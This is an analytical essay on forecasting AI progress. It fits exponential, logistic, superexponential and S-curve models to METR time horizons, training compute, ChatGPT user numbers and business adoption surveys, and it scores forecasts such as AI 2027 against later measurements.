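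The estimated growth rate for training compute also depends less on the analyst's choices than the growth rate for METR's time horizons, which changed a lot with the start date. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. In a separate analysis, it found no significant difference in slope between the trends for the top 5, top 10 and top 15 AI models.

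This is good evidence that compute has grown roughly exponentially over the long run, but much weaker evidence about the last year or two. The interval from fourfold to sixfold a year is for the average pace. If the AI models are evenly spaced, an analyst who doesn't assume a constant pace gets an interval four times as wide, on a log scale, for the pace at the end of the data, as in the worked series. Even if the fit showed no curvature, the current growth rate could be anywhere from 2.2-fold to 11-fold a year.

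### Errors that grow over time

That calculation treats the errors as independent, but the estimates for one developer can all be wrong in the same direction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. He wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations.

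backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, quotes Anthropic's statement that many of them used "considerably less." In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Claude Opus 4 series, now thinks that some of those AI models were below 10²⁶. For those, the guess was at least 1.6 doublings too high. There was an earlier case in March 2025, when, as Willison (2025) records, Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model.

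As with METR's time horizons, an error in the estimates would make the growth rate wrong only if it changed over time. Suppose the estimates were right in 2020 and four times too high by 2026. If the error grew evenly on a log scale, it added a third of a doubling a year, so the true growth was fourfold a year instead of fivefold, and the trend would still be a straight line on that scale.

If the whole error instead built up over the last two years, it would also bend the trend. Actual growth in those two years would have been 2.5-fold a year while the estimates still showed fivefold growth, so a straight line through the estimates would miss a marked slowdown. In a log-quadratic fit, the error would raise the curvature c by 0.12, which is only about one standard error and would be hard to notice.

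Kaplan's statement doesn't show that this happened. It covers one developer and gives no estimate of the error for each year. Epoch AI's trend follows the five AI models with the most compute, so if a Claude model's compute was overestimated, correcting it might only replace that model with another company's model of similar size. The statement is still a reason to distrust the latest points, and a correction would probably lower them.

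According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, because developers can use a larger share of the chips for training or train for longer.

The trend also depends on what analysts include in training compute. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had grown roughly tenfold every three to five months, from a small base, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. The sum of two exponentials with different growth rates always bends upward on a log scale. Suppose reasoning training starts at 5% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining grows fivefold a year. The doubling time of the total then falls from 4.5 months to 1.7 months within eight months, even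 though each part grows at a constant percentage rate.

Even perfect compute figures wouldn't show how fast AI ability is growing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* repeats an example from Kaplan's article, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

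### Three points on the user curve

User numbers are clearer evidence, and they rule out a steady exponential since 2023. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion for 29 September 2026. The doubling time rose from 7.7 months over the first interval to 20 months over the second. At the earlier pace, OpenAI would have had about 2.3 billion users by September 2026, almost twice the number it reported. Rounding can't plausibly explain that gap.

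A logistic curve can pass through all three points. Its odds, x/(K − x), must grow at the same rate in both intervals, which lasted 700 and 358 days. With users in millions, the condition is

(1/700) ln[800(K − 100)/(100(K − 800))] = (1/358) ln[1,200(K − 800)/(800(K − 1,200))]

The solution is K = 1,417, a ceiling of about 1.4 billion users. The inflection point falls in early August 2025.

The logistic curve's perfect fit is not evidence for it, because fitting its three parameters uses all three data points and leaves none to test it. Other three-parameter curves fit equally well. One is the Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose growth rate falls by the same proportion every month. Another is a power law with an adjustable start date, which has no ceiling. The table shows their forecasts.

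| Curve through the three points | Ceiling | September 2027 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.42 billion | 1.36 billion | 1.42 billion |
| Gompertz | 1.92 billion | 1.50 billion | 1.85 billion |
| Power law | None | 1.63 billion | 2.98 billion |

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and over a billion active users on 31 July. The July announcement did not give the counting period, but Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, cites internal data that put weekly users just short of a billion at the end of July. OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

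An analyst who had used each new figure as the third point would have obtained these ceilings:

| Third point | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| 900 million, late February 2026 | 1.02 billion |
| 1 billion, end of July 2026 | 1.09 billion |
| 1.2 billion, end of September 2026 | 1.42 billion |

By the end of September, OpenAI had already passed the first two ceilings. Early logistic fits often err in this direction.

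The extra points also count against the curve with a ceiling of 1.42 billion, which is 10% too high in February and 15% too high in July. Between October and July, the number of users grew at a rate that would double it in about 30 months. Over the next two months it grew by 20%, fast enough to double in under eight months. A logistic curve can't speed up again after it has slowed. The faster growth could be seasonal, or it could come from new products or a change in how OpenAI counts users.

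### What OpenAI counts as a user

The first two of the three main figures are for ChatGPT, while OpenAI describes the third as its "collective" weekly users. 新浪网's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, instead gives 1.2 billion for ChatGPT itself and over 35 million for two other products, ChatGPT Work and Codex. If the 1.2 billion includes those 35 million users and none of them also use ChatGPT, ChatGPT alone has 1.165 billion users and the logistic ceiling falls to 1.34 billion.

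Whether and how OpenAI counts visitors who don't log in could matter more. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie. A person who has two accounts, or who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in, can therefore count twice. It is unclear when OpenAI began to include logged-out visitors in its public figures.

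If double counting inflated all three figures by the same percentage, the logistic ceiling would be too high by that percentage. Unequal inflation would change the shape of the curve. Lowering only the last figure by 10% cuts the ceiling to 1.19 billion, and raising it by 10% increases the ceiling to 1.70 billion.

Outside counts can help, but they often measure a different quantity. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reports a June 2026 estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower. At that time, ChatGPT had fewer than a billion weekly users. Monthly figures include people who use the app less than once a week, so an analyst can't add these figures to a weekly series.

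### A limit that is too high to help

Unlike AI ability, user numbers have a known upper limit, which is the number of people online. That was about 6 billion in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Setting K to 6 billion leaves two parameters to estimate, so the first two points determine the logistic curve and the third can test it. The curve predicts 1.9 billion users in September 2026, 60% more than OpenAI reported.

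The slowdown therefore came much too early for logistic growth with a ceiling equal to the number of people online. Perhaps growth isn't logistic, or perhaps the ceiling is lower because some people have no use for ChatGPT, prefer a competitor or live where it isn't available. The number of people online is only an upper limit on the ceiling, which can rise when a company adds a product or enters a new country.

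Marketing researchers have long dealt with the same problem. In 1969 Frank Bass published a formula for the spread of a new product, known as the Bass diffusion model. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the rate at which people adopt independently, for example because of advertising, and q is the strength of imitation, which matters more as F rises. If p is zero, the Bass curve is a logistic curve. Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann reviewed 213 published fits in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (1990) and found averages of about 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 for q.

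With those averages, the proportional growth rate falls long before the number of users nears the ceiling. People who adopt independently make the number of users grow quickly at first, but their contribution soon becomes small relative to the number who have already adopted. The growth rate falls from 184% a year at 2% of the ceiling to 61% at 10%. An analyst who assumed a logistic curve would conclude from this drop that the product had reached about 70% of its ceiling, when it had reached only 10%. ChatGPT spread very fast at first, so part of its slowdown could have the same explanation.

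Bass curve forecasts from early data also have a poor record. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997) that fitted ceilings are often close to the number of adopters at the last observation, and change systematically as later data are added. Bass, Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller had acknowledged in *New Product Diffusion Models in Marketing* (1990) that by the time there are enough data for reliable estimates, it is too late to forecast with them. The Bass curve is also an imperfect model of weekly users, because it describes first-time adoption and ignores people who stop using a product.

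### Business adoption

Official surveys are slower than company announcements, but they include their questions and sampling errors. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples firms every two weeks. The share that reported using AI to produce goods or services was 3.7% in September 2023, 5.4% in February 2024 and 9.7% in early August 2025. The doubling time rose from about 9 months in the first interval to about 21 months in the second, so this series slowed too, although more than 90% of firms still did not report using AI.

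Sampling error is too small to explain the slowdown. If 30,000 firms replied, a simple random sample would give the 5.4% figure a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, or 0.03 doublings. The survey's weighting makes the true error larger, but it would have to be many times larger to account for the slowdown. Without the slowdown, adoption would have reached about 20% by August 2025.

A change in the survey question had a much larger effect. In late 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the reported share rose from about 10% to about 17%. That increase is nearly 0.8 doublings, or about 16 months of growth at the previous pace. An analyst who combined the two versions into one series would see a sudden acceleration that came mostly from the new question.

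### More users or more use

User counts give the same weight to a person who asks one question a week and a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Total use is the number of users multiplied by average use per person, so its growth rate on a log scale is the sum of their growth rates. Total use can therefore accelerate while the number of users levels off.

OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than its user base. Its annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, or about 1.6 doublings, according to *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter (You and Bye, 2026). Weekly users rose from about 700 million to a billion between the end of July 2025 and the end of July 2026, or about 0.5 doublings. Revenue per user therefore more than doubled, and accounted for about two-thirds of the revenue growth. A forecaster extrapolating from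 users would expect the business to double in about two years, whereas extrapolating from revenue would give seven or eight months.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, since it also depends on prices and includes advertising and sales to businesses. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost AI model, by 80%. Use of Luna would have to grow fivefold for its revenue to stay the same.

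## Reasons for expecting one curve rather than another

Growth in ChatGPT's user numbers slowed clearly enough to rule out a steady exponential, but several curves still fit the time-horizon data about equally well. To choose among them, forecasters have to argue from what might be causing the trend. Most of these causes would also affect things other than the trend itself, so people can test the arguments before the curves diverge.

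### Steady growth from growing inputs

A simple case for exponential growth treats a long task as a chain of steps. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains, if an AI model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent, it completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives

n ≈ 0.69/ε

With an error rate of 1% per step, the 50% time horizon is 69 steps. With a rate of 0.5%, the horizon is 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Error rates typically fall as a power of training compute. If compute grows exponentially, the error rate therefore halves at regular intervals and the time horizon grows exponentially.

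David Rein of METR suggests in an AXRP interview that time horizons may have grown exponentially because spending and compute did. Rein sees this as closer to an economic trend than to a property of a benchmark. Growth could slow if the economy can't fund ever larger data centres.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates how slower compute growth would affect time horizons, assuming that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. If compute growth fell from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the recent rate for AI chip sales, a time-horizon doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 6.3 months. Under OpenAI's own compute projection, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than if the existing trend simply continued.

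Compute growth alone can't explain how fast time horizons have grown since 2024. They began to grow about twice as fast that year, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that compute costs weren't rising any faster than before. A direct test would compare developers. If compute drives this growth, developers whose compute grows more slowly should also have slower growth in time horizons.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

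The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to accelerate even without faster research, and explains why in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while very long ones depend more on general skills, such as making plans, dividing up work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A worker uses these skills repeatedly at every scale, so improving them helps with many long tasks at once. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

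The chain of steps shows how correcting mistakes could have this effect. If an AI model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects half of its mistakes, its horizon is 138 steps. If it corrects 90%, the horizon is about 690 steps, and at 99% it is about 6,900. If the share corrected rises by the same number of percentage points each month, the horizon grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite when the share reaches 100%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that time horizons are already growing superexponentially on software tasks that are easy to check, because AI models can keep finding and fixing their errors.

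The AI Futures Project represents the effect with a number d, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If d is below 1, growth is hyperbolic. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and d is 0.92, the project's median estimate, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

The estimate of d rests largely on intuition. Eli Lifland, who wrote this part of the response, guessed the relative difficulty of different increases in task length before seeing what value of d they implied. Measured in working hours, his guesses imply that going from one week to four takes about two-thirds of the effort of going from one hour to four. They also imply that going from one year to four takes about a seventh of the effort of going from one week to four. Most of the acceleration would therefore come at lengths that AI models are only now reaching. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*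 contains a similar guess, that an AI able to do weeks of real work might need only slight modifications to do years of it.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, is sceptical that general skills let people do projects of any length. In Hilton's alternative, the difficulty of a task is that of its hardest step, and longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard one. Suppose the difficulty is the largest of t random numbers, and an AI model's ability is the largest of h numbers drawn in the same way. Each of the t + h numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the AI model succeeds with probability

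h/(t + h) = 1/(1 + t/h)

This version is METR's success curve with a steepness β of 1. Doubling the horizon means doubling h, whether the horizon starts at a minute or a year, so later doublings are no easier. The measured β for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.6, which suggests that this version is too simple. But it shows that long tasks can consist of many steps without the next doubling becoming easier.

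Hilton also thinks it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% time horizons. A member of the AI Futures Project mostly agreed about the data but replied that the case for acceleration was conceptual.

Comparing the time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could test whether extending the horizon gets easier as tasks get longer. If it does, the logarithm of the time horizon should bend upward when plotted against the ECI, which the AI Futures Project expects to keep rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). If the two measures speed up together, the cause is more likely to be faster research or a new training method. *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a similar argument for discounting the 2024 speed-up in the time horizon, because other benchmarks had sped up too.

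### Infinite time horizons

METR's original paper gives a more general reason to expect acceleration. An AI that succeeded at least 50% of the time on every task human experts can do would have an infinite 50% time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, time horizons must grow superexponentially at some point.

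The argument rests on the assumption that such an AI will arrive, and it gives little indication of when growth would become faster than exponential. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the AI arrives. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable but guesses that the acceleration will become noticeable earlier.

The requirement of 50% success at every task length is also doubtful, because people don't meet it in METR's data. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the people METR hired had a 50% time horizon of 98 minutes, and the curve fitted to their results gives a 22% success rate at 16 hours. Extended to a working month, the curve gives about 7%. An AI model could therefore beat these people at every task length and still have a finite time horizon.

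The same analysis proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task at which an AI model is more reliable than people, which is where the two success curves cross. For GPT-5 it was about 4.5 hours, while the ordinary time horizon was 2.3 hours. If the AI model's curve starts higher and falls no more steeply than the human one, the curves never cross at longer tasks and the human-relative horizon is infinite.

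The human-relative horizon becomes unstable as the slope of a model's success curve approaches the slope of the human curve. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The slope for Claude Opus 4.5 was −0.40, close to the human slope of −0.38. Where the two curves cross, the predicted success rate on both is about five in a million. If the model's slope had been −0.42 with the same 50% horizon, the curves would have crossed at roughly 16 years.

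The human results matter just as much, and METR has said that the participants had weak incentives to complete long tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would fall to 36 minutes. Paying people well to attempt much longer tasks would be a useful test. If their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer while AI models' success rate keeps falling quickly, an infinite human-relative horizon is still far off.

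The AI Futures Project suggests that the horizon could also become infinite if an AI worked so fast that it could make many attempts in the time a person needs for one. If a programmer has a 2% chance of completing a task, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. But the AI would have to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easier in software than in many other kinds of work.

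An infinite time horizon would also mean less than it seems to. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares METR's time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. If an AI model's error rate falls steadily from 1% of steps to zero over a year, the average run between mistakes rises from 100 steps to 200 after six months and 1,200 after eleven, then becomes infinite. Yet the share of steps it gets right rises only from 99% to 100%. Such a model could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, and other AI models could be far more capable.

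### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback from AI research could accelerate every measure of ability, not just time horizons. Let A be the ability of the best AI model, and suppose that it improves at a speed f(A), so that

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is exponential if the speed of AI improvement, f(A), rises in proportion to the ability of AI, A. Ord's condition for superexponential growth is that f(A)/A increases without limit, so doubling the ability of AI must eventually more than double the speed of improvement.

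Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, must meet a stricter condition. Each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), and the total time to reach infinity, ∫dA/f(A), must be finite. The table shows that the two conditions differ only slightly.

| Speed of improvement, f(A) | Growth | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Double exponential | No |
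| A (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A² | Hyperbolic | Yes |

The second row could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A.

These equations assume that each improvement feeds back instantly, but developers have to train an AI model and deploy it before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If it can't fall below some positive minimum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so growth can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each round.

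Suppose that ability doubles in every round, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds would take five years in total. If no round can take less than a month, growth speeds up for 17 rounds, or 50 months, and then continues exponentially at 12 doublings a year. The data for the first 50 months would be the same with or without this minimum.

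Ord considers such a limit likely and describes a path that includes all three kinds of growth. Growth is exponential while humans do the research, then becomes superexponential as AI help shortens the rounds. Once the rounds are as short as possible, growth is exponential again, but faster than before. Eventually ability nears a ceiling, and the last part of the path is logistic.

Whether f(A) rises more than proportionally depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Tadepalli tests this in a model of AI research with fixed computing power and human staff. For a more than proportional rise, every doubling of research effort must more than double both the research that AI can do on tasks it has already taken over and the limit set by the tasks that still need people. At baseline values these two returns are 1.07 and 3.45, both above the threshold of 1, but their 95% intervals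 (0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22) extend below it. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't a probability, since the simulations only span the published evidence.

Other estimates are just as inconclusive. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that software progress keeps accelerating once AI has automated AI research. In 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, better choices of experiments were enough to make each doubling faster than the last. These figures measure somewhat different things, but none of them justifies assuming that acceleration would sustain itself.

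One serious objection is that, as Rein points out, a lack of compute and data could hold back progress even if AI increased the supply of talent by several orders of magnitude. Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments need, so it can't be used to answer this objection.

The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either, because AI help could raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Better evidence would be how fast the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance is falling. In Tadepalli's analysis, knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, more than all the other inputs combined. Both conditions held in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth.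 Ord also suggests requiring developers to report their generation times. If these stop falling while AI does a growing share of the research, the superexponential phase is probably ending.

### Limited inputs and one-time gains

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year for long, because five more years would multiply it by about 3,000. The AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible limits, and *METR Time Horizons* estimates that further scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

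These limits are a good reason to expect slower growth, but not necessarily a ceiling. If the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, slower compute growth gives a slower exponential. Time horizons would level off only if compute stopped growing and developers also ran out of ways to use it better. A slowdown in inputs should appear in chip output, data centre spending and electricity supply before it appears in time horizons.

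Ord mentions another possible limit, which is that performance may level off only on tasks whose answers no program can check. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which trains AI models by rewarding successful answers, on tasks where a program can check them. A widening gap between progress on the two kinds of task would be evidence for this limit.

Reinforcement learning may also have given AI a temporary boost. In the earlier example, compute for reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, grows fast enough to catch up with pretraining compute in about seven months. After that, developers can't keep expanding it at the same rate without enormously increasing their total budget. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling time of seven months.

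METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown, but it is an average over a period, so it could miss a recent one. The share of training compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning would be more informative. If that share has stopped rising and time horizons keep growing as fast as before, something other than a shift of compute to reinforcement learning must be sustaining the growth.

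A difference between the 50% and 80% time horizons gives the one-time explanation some support. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon had jumped, while its 80% horizon was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. One of them thought the 80% series looked like a burst of progress from reinforcement learning followed by a return to the earlier slope. But the jump in the 50% horizon may have been measurement noise, as some METR staff suspected.

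### How successive S-curves add up

Even if every training method eventually runs out, another one may replace it. Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about this case, with each method following its own S-curve. They multiply k logistic curves together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(x) is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The inflection points are α apart, and α is at least 2. Before x = 0, the product grows almost exactly as e^(kx). Between x = 0 and the last inflection point, it grows more and more slowly. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can double at most twice more.

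The theorem is easier to understand through growth rates, which add when curves are multiplied. Each curve contributes a growth rate of 1 at first, half that at its inflection point and almost nothing later. The total is therefore roughly the number of curves that haven't reached their inflection points.

Suppose there are five methods, each of which initially contributes one doubling a year, with inflection points three years apart. Growth starts at five doublings a year. It falls to about four midway between the first two inflection points, then to three, two and one in the later gaps. Ge and colleagues describe growth as exponential until the last inflection point, with a shrinking base, but over the full period it clearly slows. Growth at the end of a 2.5-year window is only about 0.8 doublings a year slower than at the start. With data like the worked series, the curvature test would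 detect that slowdown about one time in ten.

The theorem assumes a fixed list of methods that all grow exponentially from the start. This fits reasoning training poorly, since developers introduced it on a large scale only in 2024. To fit METR's data, Ge and colleagues use a more realistic formula, in which reasoning multiplies basic ability by 1 plus a term that starts close to zero, so a new method contributes almost nothing until its term grows.

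With factors of that kind, a steady supply of new methods produces exponential growth. If one method arrives every year and each eventually multiplies the time horizon by 8, the horizon doubles three times a year on average while they keep arriving. Growth ends once new methods stop arriving and the last one has matured. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a plateau is near. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but they see no guarantee that this will continue.

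Their argument also assumes that the methods' effects multiply. They justify this by saying that reasoning needs a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do. If the effects added instead, each new method would have to contribute seven times as much as all earlier progress to multiply the time horizon by 8, so steady exponential growth would be much harder to sustain.

Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, is the usual precedent for exponential growth that outlasts individual methods. But Ord notes that it has needed ever more labour and capital, so each doubling cost more even while the trend stayed steady. Moore's law is also famous because it lasted, which makes it a poor guide to how often a new method replaces an old one in time to keep growth going.

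To tell whether AI still has a good supply of new methods, researchers would need to know how much of each year's improvement comes from recent ones. A large share would favour continued exponential growth. If most gains came from expanding older methods, and each doubling took more staff and money than the last, a slowdown would be more likely.

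## How forecasts from the same data have disagreed

Forecasters who weighed these reasons differently have made predictions for specific dates, some of which have passed. Most of them started from METR's time horizons but chose different curves. They also forecast different things, and that often mattered as much as the choice of curve.

### METR's straight line

In METR's March 2025 announcement, Bloom and colleagues extrapolated the seven-month doubling time. They projected that AI models would be able to complete a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend lasted another two to four years, and month-long projects if it lasted to the end of the decade.

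The table extends two lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. One doubles every seven months and the other every 3.5 months, which was METR's estimate at the time for AI models from 2024 onward.

| Date | Seven-month line | 3.5-month line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.4 hours | 5.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.0 hours | 9.4 hours | 12 hours |
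| November 2026 (several AI models) | 7.5 hours | 57 hours | about 40 hours |

METR changed its tasks along the way, but the measurements are much closer to the faster line. AI models reached week-long tasks about 20 months after the announcement, before METR's two-to-four-year range began. Growth has stayed close to a straight line on a log scale, but with a doubling time shorter than seven months. Month-long tasks are two more doublings away. AI models would reach them in mid-2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, and in early 2028 even at seven months per doubling.

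Forecasters who adjusted to the latest data erred in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt had thought very fast progress in 2025 might bring an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short, and Greenblatt concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2029 was substantially less likely. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, 2.3 doublings above Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 covered 1.3 of those doublings within about three weeks, and in February Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative.

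### How the AI 2027 simulation accelerates

The best-known accelerating forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecast estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

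The simpler of their two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and doubles until it reaches the length each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in the median case. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to a shrinking one and 10% to a lengthening one. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

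In the shrinking case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months of work, which is ten doublings above 15 minutes. Lifland chose ten years, 80 times as long, to allow for the gap between METR's tests and real work. The table shows when the median curves reach each length.

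| Required 80% time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Effect of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 | 16 months |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 | 36 months |
| Effect of the requirement | 28 months | 8 months | |

With a constant doubling time, the two forecasters' task-length requirements for a superhuman coder would be met more than two years apart. On the accelerating curve, they would be met only eight months apart, because the later doublings are so quick. Anyone who accepts that curve therefore has little reason to argue about which requirement is right.

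These dates leave out two later steps. The simulation adds time for making the AI cheaper and faster, with a median of four months, and it speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research. The second step applies to every curve, so even the "exponential" option accelerates. With both steps included, the median was 2027 for both forecasters. When they also considered evidence outside the simulation, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters gave 2033.

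### titotal's criticism and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, objected that the date when the time horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting time horizon. That date is 45 months away whether AI models can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones. A Reddit user ran the simulation with 15 nanoseconds and still got a median of 2035.

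The AI Futures Project replied that the doubling time depends on what AI models can already do, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Fifteen nanoseconds is 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each of those doublings also took 10% less time than the one before, the first would take 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after 163 years.

This answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depended heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which the original simulation treated as certain. If each doubling took 8% less time, the date when growth becomes infinite would be 56 months away instead of 45, and at 15% it would be 30 months away. The caption of the graph in *AI 2027* gave 15%.

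titotal also ran the simulation backwards. It fitted past time horizons poorly and implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced most of this to a programming error. The simulation raises the speed of research from 1.1 times normal at the start to 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives. The programmers had meant it to interpolate only the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 times normal at the halfway point. Instead it interpolated the whole multiplier and gave 3.06.

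Fixing the error delayed Lifland's median for the time-horizon method by about nine months. Together with other corrections, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. None of these changes came from METR's data.

The second method began with a logistic curve fitted to the record scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and counted a score of 1.5 as mastery. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date of mastery by only about half a year. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never master the benchmark. The simulation drew the date of mastery from ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves,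 not from this curve.

In a last test, titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's data. The curves looked almost the same over the data, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique but drew the opposite conclusion about the weights, deciding on conceptual grounds that a 45% weight on superexponential growth had been too low.

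### Scoring the accelerating line

*AI 2027* graphed 80% time horizons as an accelerating line. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdko read the line as reaching four hours at the end of 2025. The best measurements by then were 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to METR's announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The record was therefore 2.9 doublings below the line. METR's correction in March 2026 raised 80% time horizons a little, but even a 50% increase would have left the record at 48 minutes, 2.3 doublings below the line.

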